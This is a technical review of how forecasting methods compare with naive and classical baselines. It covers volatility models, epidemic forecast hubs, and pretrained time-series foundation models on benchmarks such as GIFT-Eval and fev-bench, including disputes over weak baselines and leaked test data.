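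### Volatility

The volatility of a share or currency measures how much its price moves, whatever the direction. Researchers calculate a day's realized variance by summing the squared price changes over short intervals, often five minutes, and take the square root to get realized volatility. Volatile days tend to follow volatile days, so realized volatility is much easier to predict than the price.

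The standard baseline is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Corsi introduced in 2009. It predicts tomorrow's volatility from the averages over the last day, five days and 22 days:

$$\hat\sigma_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\sigma_t + \beta_2\,\bar\sigma_{t}^{(5)} + \beta_3\,\bar\sigma_{t}^{(22)}$$

This is an AR(22) with restrictions on its weights. With β values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the latest day gets a weight of 0.469, each of the next four days 0.069 and each of the 17 days before that 0.009. The model can therefore use the past month's values while estimating four coefficients instead of 23. By the approximation for estimation error, four coefficients add 1.6% to the squared error with 250 days of data, and 23 add 9.2%.

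*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* compared eight econometric models with nine pretrained forecasters on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, with data up to January 2026. It re-estimated each econometric model daily on the latest 1,000 days. The pretrained models were not fitted to the data and used the same 1,000 days as input, except Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), which can take only 512.

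The main measure was QLIKE, a loss function for variance forecasts. If R is the realized variance divided by the forecast variance, the loss is

$$R - \ln R - 1$$

The loss is zero for a perfect forecast, 0.31 if the forecast is half the actual variance and 0.19 if it is double, so it penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily. The comparison model was a HAR model fitted to the logarithm of volatility (Log-HAR). The table shows how far each model's loss was above or below Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets.

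| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | −1.6% | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | −0.3% | +6.0% | +14.9% |
| Sundial | −0.1% | +8.7% | +18.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt, base version | +6.5% | +8.8% | +18.0% |
| Lag-Llama | +53.5% | +58.8% | +2.4% |
| HAR | −0.1% | +0.8% | +6.8% |
| ARMA, orders chosen by BIC | +0.6% | +5.1% | +13.3% |

Of the nine pretrained models, only TTM beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, by 1.1 to 1.6%. It is the smallest, with under a million parameters. Six did worse than Log-HAR at every horizon. A user who picked a pretrained model at random would have risked losing far more accuracy than they could have gained by picking the best one.

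TTM's advantage one and five days ahead came mostly from the overall level of its forecasts. Every model underestimated variance on average, and those that underestimated it least scored better on QLIKE. Once all the models' forecasts were rescaled to correct for this, TTM no longer beat Log-HAR at those horizons, though it was still the most accurate at 22 days. For an investor targeting constant volatility, TTM was worth a few hundredths of a percentage point a year before trading costs. The average of the TTM and Log-HAR forecasts did as well as the best single model.

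The choice of measure affected the ranking of other models. TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-Bolt had lower mean squared error than Log-HAR at every horizon, but these results don't show which model would have the lowest mean absolute error (MAE). Log-HAR includes a correction that turns its median forecast into a mean, and researchers who score it on MAE should leave the correction out.

The study has no last-value forecast, but its data suggest how one would have performed. For the shares, the correlation between realized variance on neighbouring days averages 0.60, falling to 0.10 for days 22 apart. Using the formula for a mean-reverting series, the naive forecast's MAE would be about 12% higher than that of the best one-lag forecast at one day and 35% higher at 22 days. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a normal distribution, while volatility is skewed. Still, the last value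 alone would be a much easier volatility baseline to beat than HAR.

### Epidemics

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from dozens of research groups. Its baseline took the latest weekly count as the central forecast for every horizon and used past week-to-week changes to calculate the range around it.

The Hub scored forecasts by the weighted interval score, which combines the absolute error of the central forecast with penalties for wide ranges and for ranges that miss the outcome. If a forecast has no range, the score is the absolute error. A model can therefore score better than the baseline without a better central forecast if its range is more accurate.

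In *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2022), Cramer, Ray, Lopez and colleagues evaluated 27 models that had consistently forecast US deaths. Two-thirds of them beat the baseline, and a combination of the groups' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Deaths follow reported cases by a few weeks, so these models had useful early information that a baseline repeating the last value does not use.

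*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts by 24 teams for one to four weeks ahead. Most models beat the baseline overall, but even the best were unreliable when cases were rising or falling fast. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half.

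A simple example shows why extrapolating growth in an outbreak can be less accurate than repeating the last value. Suppose weekly hospital admissions are 100, 150, 225, 300, 300, 225, 150 and 100. One forecaster repeats the last value. Another assumes that the latest weekly growth rate will continue. A third assumes that half of the growth, measured in logarithms, carries over each week, which is an AR(1) on the log changes with a coefficient of 0.5.

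| Forecast | MAE, 1 week ahead | MAE, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 58 | 115 |
| Latest growth continues | 39 | 146 |
| Half of the growth carries over | 42 | 96 |

Extrapolating growth is the most accurate method one week ahead but the least accurate two weeks ahead, because it overshoots badly at the peak. In the fourth week, it forecasts 533 admissions for the sixth, but the actual number is 225. The autoregression on log changes is more accurate than the last value at both horizons. It is a simple second baseline for epidemic data, and it is harder to beat than the last value while an outbreak is growing steadily.

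Influenza results can change a lot between seasons. FluSight, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecasting programme, asks teams to predict weekly hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead and uses a similar last-value baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Mathis et al., 2024) found that 6 of 23 models beat this baseline in the 2021–22 season and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The combined forecast ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. Flu activity was unusually low in 2021–22 and rose early and steeply in 2022–23. This probably explains much of the difference, since the last value is hardest to beat when admissions change slowly. A model may beat the baseline in one season and lose to it in the next without having become worse.

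Google Flu Trends estimated current flu activity from web searches. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani, 2014) compared it with a simple model that used only older CDC reports and the time of year. Google's mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.486 percentage points of doctor visits, and the simple model's was 0.311. Combining the two reduced it to 0.232, so the search data did add information, but judging Google's estimates without a baseline had hidden how little they achieved by themselves.

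Health agencies often revise their counts as late reports arrive, so a fair baseline repeats the count available on the day of the forecast, not the revised one.

### Machine-learning papers without a naive forecast

Researchers who propose new neural networks often test them on exchange rates and share prices, where the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is hardest to beat. Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025), in *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, point out that many such papers compare complex models only with each other. If five networks have errors between 2% and 15% higher than the naive forecast's, the best network's error is 11% lower than the worst's, which looks like progress in a table that leaves out the naive forecast.

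Beck and colleagues tested eight methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, boosted trees and several neural networks. No method consistently beat the naive forecast on two popular data sets of exchange rates and share prices. The machine-learning models lost more accuracy than the statistical ones on the highly volatile series. Many methods significantly beat the naive forecast on price indices, which are more predictable.

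The naive forecast, however, is a weak baseline for a price index because it assumes zero inflation, and prices rise in most years. The drift forecast or Atkeson and Ohanian's four-quarter rule would better test whether the complex methods had learned anything beyond the trend.

Stale prices in financial data can also favour the last-value forecast. The US Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) lists their treatment among the choices that researchers have to make when cleaning such data. If a bond doesn't trade for three days and the data set repeats its old price, the last-value forecast is exactly right on those days. Leaving in these prices lowers the naive forecast's MAE without making it more useful to a trader.

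### Choosing between the last value and an autoregression

An autoregression forecasts better than the last value where a series returns to its mean or its changes persist, but not where past data don't help to predict the next change. The better baseline can therefore differ within the same market. Decades of research have found little that reliably predicts next month's change in a major exchange rate, so the last value is the baseline to beat. But the realized variance of the euro against the dollar has a correlation of 0.57 from one day to the next. With that correlation, repeating yesterday's variance explains about 14% of the variation, and a one-lag autoregression explains about 32%.

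## Results for neural and pretrained forecasters

Pretrained forecasters extend the approach that won M5, in which one model learns from thousands of related series. Their developers train one network on millions of series from many fields, and users apply it to a new series without fitting anything.

### Networks trained on one dataset

A neural forecaster takes a window of recent values, such as the last 96 hours, and outputs the next 24. Training uses many such windows from the dataset, compares each output with the values that followed, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error. The simplest version has a single layer, so each forecast is a weighted sum of the values in the window. This is a direct autoregression, with separate weights for each horizon. Larger networks can represent nonlinear patterns. An LSTM processes the window one value at a time and carries a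 memory forward. N-BEATS passes the window through a stack of blocks that each forecast part of the signal. A transformer splits the window into pieces and learns how much weight to give each one.

In 2023 Zeng and colleagues showed that a linear model matched or beat a generation of transformers. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* cites this result as part of a history of disputed gains. Later networks have done better against classical methods. On the 100 tasks of *fev-bench*, the transformer PatchTST, trained separately on each task, had a MASE 18% lower than the seasonal naive forecast, compared with 12% lower for automatic ARIMA.

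The advantage of such networks can depend on the forecast horizon. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on daily prices of more than 100 used phones and laptops in Poland. One to seven days ahead, all the models had percentage errors near 0.72%, and the naive forecast was competitive. A year ahead, N-BEATS had an error of 8.5%, against 14.9% for the best statistical method.

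Averaging the data explains much of the short-horizon result. Buczyński and colleagues replaced each price with the average of the latest 30 days, so tomorrow's value shares 29 of its 30 days with today's, and a forecast that repeats today's value is almost right. The one-year result is more informative, but the data run only from January 2022 to March 2025, which leaves few separate years to test on.

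### How a pretrained forecaster works

*t0* (2026) describes a typical pretrained forecaster, with 102 million weights. Its developers trained it on about 24 million series, about 3 million of them real and the rest synthetic or mixtures of real ones. The network divides a series into patches of 32 values and learns to predict each patch from the earlier ones.

To forecast a new series, the user supplies up to 8,192 past values. The software rescales them, and the network outputs up to 1,024 future values in one pass without updating its weights. It gives five quantiles for each future value, and the median serves as the point forecast.

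A pretrained network has no coefficients to estimate on the new series, so it avoids the estimation error of a fitted ARIMA model. It may also have learned patterns that ARIMA represents poorly, such as a daily cycle within a weekly one. But it can't adjust its weights to a series unlike those in its training data, and on a true random walk it can't beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

### Scores on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

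GIFT-Eval, the standard benchmark for pretrained forecasters, has 97 tasks from 23 datasets. Its point-forecast score is the geometric mean across tasks of a method's MASE divided by the seasonal naive forecast's, so the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.000 and lower is better. In September 2026 TimesFM-3.0 scored 0.667, and *t0* lists 17 other pretrained models with scores of up to 0.788. The only simple method *t0* lists is the seasonal naive forecast, and it omits the other statistical methods, which it describes as systematically outperformed.

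*fev-bench* covers simple methods more fully. Its skill score is the percentage by which a method's error is below the seasonal naive forecast's, again using a geometric mean. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the 20 other methods in which a method had the lower error. These are results for MASE:

| Method | Skill score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5% | 87.2% |
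| TiRex (pretrained) | 30.0% | 77.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 26.5% | 61.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7% | 52.4% |
| SCUM (combination of classical methods) | 16.4% | 47.7% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.6% | 36.2% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 20.0% |
| Last value | −16.7% | 18.2% |
| Drift | −18.1% | 15.4% |

The choice of naive forecast strongly affects these error reductions. If the baseline were the last value instead of the seasonal naive forecast, automatic ARIMA's error reduction would double from 12% to 24%, and Chronos-2's would rise from 36% to 45%.

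The skill scores of the simple methods stay the same when new models join the leaderboard, because the reference is fixed. By September 2026 the leaderboard had 29 methods. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top five were TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0.

Leading models still lose to simple methods on some tasks. Chronos-2 lost 12.8% of its comparisons, presumably most often to other pretrained models. If it lost no more often to weaker methods than to stronger ones, it lost to automatic ARIMA on at most about 17% of tasks and to the seasonal naive and last-value forecasts on at most about 14% each. Under the same assumption, TiRex, which lost more comparisons overall, lost to ARIMA on at most about 31% of tasks.

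Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from extra inputs, such as prices and holidays, which ARIMA did not receive. TiRex uses only past values of the series, so it is a fairer comparison. Its error is 21% lower than ARIMA's. Most of the benchmark's creators worked at Amazon when they built it, and some of the creators also developed Chronos, but TiRex comes from another group.

To save time, the researchers fitted the ARIMA baseline to only the latest 1,000 values and limited its season length to 200 steps, which is shorter than the daily cycle in the 13 of 100 tasks that use one-minute or five-minute data. On four other tasks, ARIMA ran out of time and received the seasonal naive forecast's score. Even if a better setup cut ARIMA's error by a fifth on all 17 tasks, its overall error would fall by only about 4%.

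### Where classical methods overtake

A classical method needs data from the series it forecasts, while a pretrained one can forecast without fitting. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) measured how much data classical methods need to match pretrained ones. On 30 public datasets, they fitted a seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and boosted trees to between 2% and 100% of the training data. They compared the best of these with the best of six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families.

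The best pretrained model beat every classical method at every training size on 16 of the 30 datasets. A classical method overtook it with at most 5% of the training data on six datasets, and with 20% to 100% on the other eight. Pretrained models regained the lead on two of these 14, so they led on 18 datasets when all the training data was used.

| Dataset | Best pretrained (MASE) | Best classical (MASE) |
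|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 0.381 | 1.291 (boosted trees) |
| Electricity use, hourly | 0.369 | 0.454 (seasonal naive) |
| M4, daily | 0.558 | 0.563 (ARIMA) |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 1.061 | 0.963 (seasonal naive) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) |
| Wind farms, every minute | 0.269 | 0.230 (ARIMA) |
| M3, monthly | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |

The early classical wins were mostly on smooth, persistent series, where simple extrapolation is hard to beat. On exchange rates, the seasonal naive forecast repeated the last five days. On a random walk, repeating only the last value would give an error about 7% lower over the 30-day horizon, so the pretrained models probably trailed the right baseline by more than the table shows.

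With all the training data, ARIMA was the best classical method on 11 datasets, the seasonal naive forecast on seven, and exponential smoothing and boosted trees on six each. A paper that reports only one of these methods can therefore overstate a pretrained model's advantage.

Jerome and Simon also severely limited their ARIMA models, fitting them to at most the latest 200 values and capping the season length at 24 steps. The models therefore used a six-hour season on 15-minute data with a daily cycle of 96 steps, and a 24-week season instead of a 52-week one on weekly flu data. At least four of the 16 datasets on which pretrained models always led have cycles longer than 24 steps. Better ARIMA models might have changed the result on some of these, though the seasonal naive forecast, which used the right season, also lost there.

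The design had other limits. Jerome and Simon reduced each collection of series to one average series. As in the marketplace study, the best method for an aggregate may not be the best for the individual series. They also tested on at most five forecast windows per dataset.

For series with fewer than 700 training values and some seasonality, they suggest starting with a pretrained model and comparing it with classical methods again as data accumulate. Ten datasets met these conditions, and classical methods eventually overtook pretrained models on five of them. Training the pretrained models further on the target series was rarely worthwhile. A light form of this, which adjusts a small set of added weights, reduced the error by a median of 0.6% but increased it by more than 5% on 11 datasets.

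### Two results on cloud data

Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six pretrained models on four groups of series recording requests to Huawei's cloud, with horizons of 30, 96 and 336 five-minute steps. The seasonal naive forecast had a lower MASE than every pretrained model in all 12 combinations of group and horizon. At 96 steps, its error was half of TimesFM's on one group and just over a quarter of TimesFM's on another.

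The best pretrained model, VisionTS, mostly copied the last day's values. On one group of series, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with the seasonal naive forecasts. A linear model refitted every 200 steps beat most of the pretrained models, though VisionTS had a lower error in five of the 12 cases.

The test put the pretrained models at a disadvantage. They received only 520 past values, less than two daily cycles of 288 steps, so they had little chance to detect the daily pattern. The researchers gave the seasonal naive forecast the length of the day, while they fitted the linear model to all the data available up to that point. Current models such as *t0* can take 8,192 values, or about 28 days at this sampling rate.

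Hugging Face's *BOOM leaderboard*, which scores forecasts of cloud-monitoring data, has the opposite result. The pretrained model Toto has a MASE of 0.617, scaled by the naive forecast's MASE, and automatic ARIMA has 0.824. Six other pretrained models score between 0.71 and 0.74, while VisionTS scores 0.991, almost the same as the naive forecast. Datadog, a cloud-monitoring company, built both Toto and the benchmark, so Toto may have an advantage on this kind of data. But the six other models also beat ARIMA, which suggests that Toner and colleagues' result does not apply to cloud data in general.

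### The dispute over weak baselines

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) accepts that pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, because they remove the need to choose and fit a model for each series, but he does not think anyone has shown that they are more accurate in general. He cites a 2024 review by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers on these models often implement statistical baselines badly, select them to suit the result or leave them out. Some papers also test classical methods one at a time, although the studies that established them as strong baselines averaged forecasts from several.

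Jerome and Simon's baseline, with its six-hour season, is badly built, and so is any GIFT-Eval comparison in which the seasonal naive forecast is the only baseline. In the volatility study, most pretrained models lost to a well-chosen autoregression, which shows how much a strong baseline can change the outcome.

However, *fev-bench* includes SCUM, a combination of the kind critics ask for, which takes the median of four forecasts and came sixth in M4. SCUM's error is 5% lower than automatic ARIMA's, but TiRex's is 16% lower than SCUM's. Weak baselines therefore account for part, but not all, of the advantage that many papers report for pretrained models.

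Hyndman also argues that classical models are fast and need little compute, so a small gain in accuracy may not justify a neural network. That description is true of exponential smoothing and Theta but less so of automatic ARIMA. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, ARIMA took a median of 3.8 seconds per series, compared with 0.02 seconds for Chronos-2 on the same hardware.

### The dispute over leaked test data

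Almost every public benchmark uses data that were available when developers trained their models. Hyndman cites Meyer and colleagues (2025), who examined 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. He adds that a model can learn about shocks such as COVID-19 from other series of the same period.

Both large benchmarks rely on developers to report overlap between their training data and the benchmark's test data. *TW3Cast* (2026) counted 129 complete GIFT-Eval entries on 14 September 2026, too many for anyone to check each model's training data. *Reverso* (2026) excluded one version of Chronos-2 from its main comparison because that version had trained on datasets in GIFT-Eval.

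*fev-bench* replaces a model's results on any task whose data it trained on with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, which reported no overlap. TimesFM 2.5 had overlap on 10% of tasks and Moirai 2.0 on 28%. Excluding Moirai and the ten tasks with overlap for any other model did not change the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't account for overlap that developers failed to notice or report.

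Models that were not trained on real time series give further evidence about leakage. *TabPFN-3.5*, a general network for tables with no time-series fine-tuning, came sixth of 29 on fev-bench, using software that converts each series into a table of calendar and seasonal features. It is unlikely to have memorised the test series. But a version of Chronos trained only on synthetic series had an error just 3% below automatic ARIMA's on the M4 data that Galindo Padilha and colleagues used. Leakage may therefore account for more of the apparent gain on some kinds of data than on others.

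### Seven groups of series from 2026

The cleanest test of a pretrained model uses data from after its release, because the model can't have been trained on those values. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 methods on values recorded from 1 January 2026 onwards. They state that all six pretrained models came out before that date. The other methods were four classical ones and three trained on each dataset (LightGBM, an LSTM and N-BEATS). They used 2,254 series in seven groups, with horizons of 14 days, 13 weeks, 8 months or 48 hours.

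This table gives the mean MASE of the seasonal naive forecast, automatic ARIMA and the pretrained model with the lowest error in each group.

| Group | Series | Seasonal naive | Automatic ARIMA | Best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 1.080 | 0.928 | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.642 | 1.505 | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.822 | 0.853 | 0.620 (Chronos-2) |
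| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.359 | 1.191 | 1.043 (Chronos-2) |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.142 | 1.024 | 0.895 (Chronos-2) |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.443 | 1.183 | 1.155 (Chronos-2) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.502 | 2.390 (Chronos-2) |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the methods on each series and used rank tests to judge the differences. Pretrained models won the first five groups, with errors 12 to 29% below ARIMA's. They would still have won without TimesFM-3, the newest model, since the best pretrained errors would rise by only about 1% in the two groups it led.

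On electricity, the Theta method ranked first with a MASE of 1.045, about 10% below the best pretrained model's. The comparison covered only 46 series, and no pretrained model differed significantly from Theta, so this is only weak evidence in favour of the classical method.

On exchange rates, the test detected no difference among the 13 methods. The paper gives a seven-day season for daily series, but the score of 2.405 looks like that of a last-value forecast. On a random walk, repeating the last value would give a MASE of about 2.6 over 14 steps, while repeating values from seven trading days earlier would give about 1.2 on a seven-day scale. Either way, no method usefully improved on the naive forecast, which agrees with decades of research on currencies.

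N-BEATS, a network trained separately on each dataset, also had a lower error than ARIMA in the five groups that pretrained models won. On air quality, its MASE of 0.903 was within 1% of the best pretrained model's.

The study uses a single forecast origin per group, and 1 January is an unusual one. For daily page views, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the last week of December, when many people are on holiday. The weather results cover only two days at 300 locations, so one weather system could affect many series at once. For both reasons, the rank tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

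### Familiar kinds of data

Testing a pretrained model on new values doesn't rule out an advantage from having trained on similar series. TimesFM's developers describe its training data as mostly Wikipedia page views, about 100 billion values running to late 2023. The model had not trained on page views from 2026, but it had trained on many earlier ones.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested for this by comparing pretrained models with each other on the same series, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out. The two TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places better than the three Chronos models on Wikipedia data, compared with 0.09 places better on the other four kinds of data. Neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor the randomness of the series explained where pretrained models did best.

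Chronos-2 also beat the best classical method on Wikipedia, by 21% on daily data, 26% on weekly and 17% on monthly. TimesFM-3's error was 6% lower than Chronos-2's on daily data, 3% lower on weekly and slightly higher on monthly. Familiarity with Wikipedia can therefore explain only a small part of TimesFM-3's lead over classical methods, unless Chronos-2 also trained on similar data.

Weather data are not new to these models either. The weather group comes from the ERA5 archive, and GIFT-Eval's public training collection includes a large ERA5 dataset, which *t0*'s developers excluded from training because of its size. A stricter test would use kinds of data that no model has trained on, but for that, developers would have to publish what their training data contain.

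### The preregistered carbon-intensity test

In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Botten Nicolaysen (2026) forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (the greenhouse gas emitted per unit generated) for nine Nordic electricity zones, 96 hours ahead. He preregistered the study, fixing and time-stamping the design and analysis code before running the pretrained models. These were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026.

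He ran the comparison once on 2025 data, which the models might have trained on, and once on forecasts starting after Timestral's release. The scores are mean absolute percentage errors, averaged over the nine zones.

| Test period | Forecast origins | Pretrained models | Seasonal ARIMA | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 361 | 6.2–6.4% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| 16–29 October 2026 | 14 | 8.0–8.5% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

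On the 2025 data, all three pretrained models were significantly better than both baselines, with errors 13 to 18% lower. After the release, their errors were 8 to 14% lower. These differences of 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points were below the preregistered detection limit of 2.99 points, so all six comparisons were reported as "not determined".

That rule was probably too strict. He had based the threshold on the difference between the two baselines, and the pretrained models' lead over the baselines varied less from day to day than that difference did. Four of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Still, 14 overlapping forecasts from one fortnight are a small sample. The lead shrank by at most 0.4 points between the two periods, which is too little to indicate leakage with so few forecasts.

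Botten Nicolaysen used the same ARIMA orders for all nine zones instead of selecting them automatically, and estimated the coefficients once, on data ending about a year before each test period. The model still received the latest 45 days of data before each forecast. Choosing the orders separately for each zone and re-estimating the coefficients regularly might have narrowed the gap.

### What the new data settle

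Critics can't use memorised test values to explain why the models' errors were 12 to 29% lower than automatic ARIMA's on page views, weather and air quality, because those values did not exist when the developers trained the models. ARIMA was also a reasonable baseline there, except on the weekly series. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a standard automatic search with a 24-hour season for hourly data, and gave every method the same history. For the weekly series, they set the season length to 1 to keep the search manageable, which left ARIMA without a yearly cycle.

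They didn't include an average of classical methods. On fev-bench, such an average had about 5% lower error than ARIMA, which would be too little to close gaps of 12% or more. The developers' claim that gains persist on fresh data therefore holds for the groups with gaps that large.

The size of the gain on other data is much less certain, because the two studies cover only a few kinds of data over short periods, and many of the series resemble data that developers commonly use for training. The tie on exchange rates and Theta's first place on electricity also show that a high average leaderboard score doesn't guarantee a gain on a particular series. Forecasters can check for a gain on their own data with a rolling-origin evaluation that uses forecast origins after the model's release and compares the model with the last value, the seasonal naive forecast and a properly configured ARIMA model.
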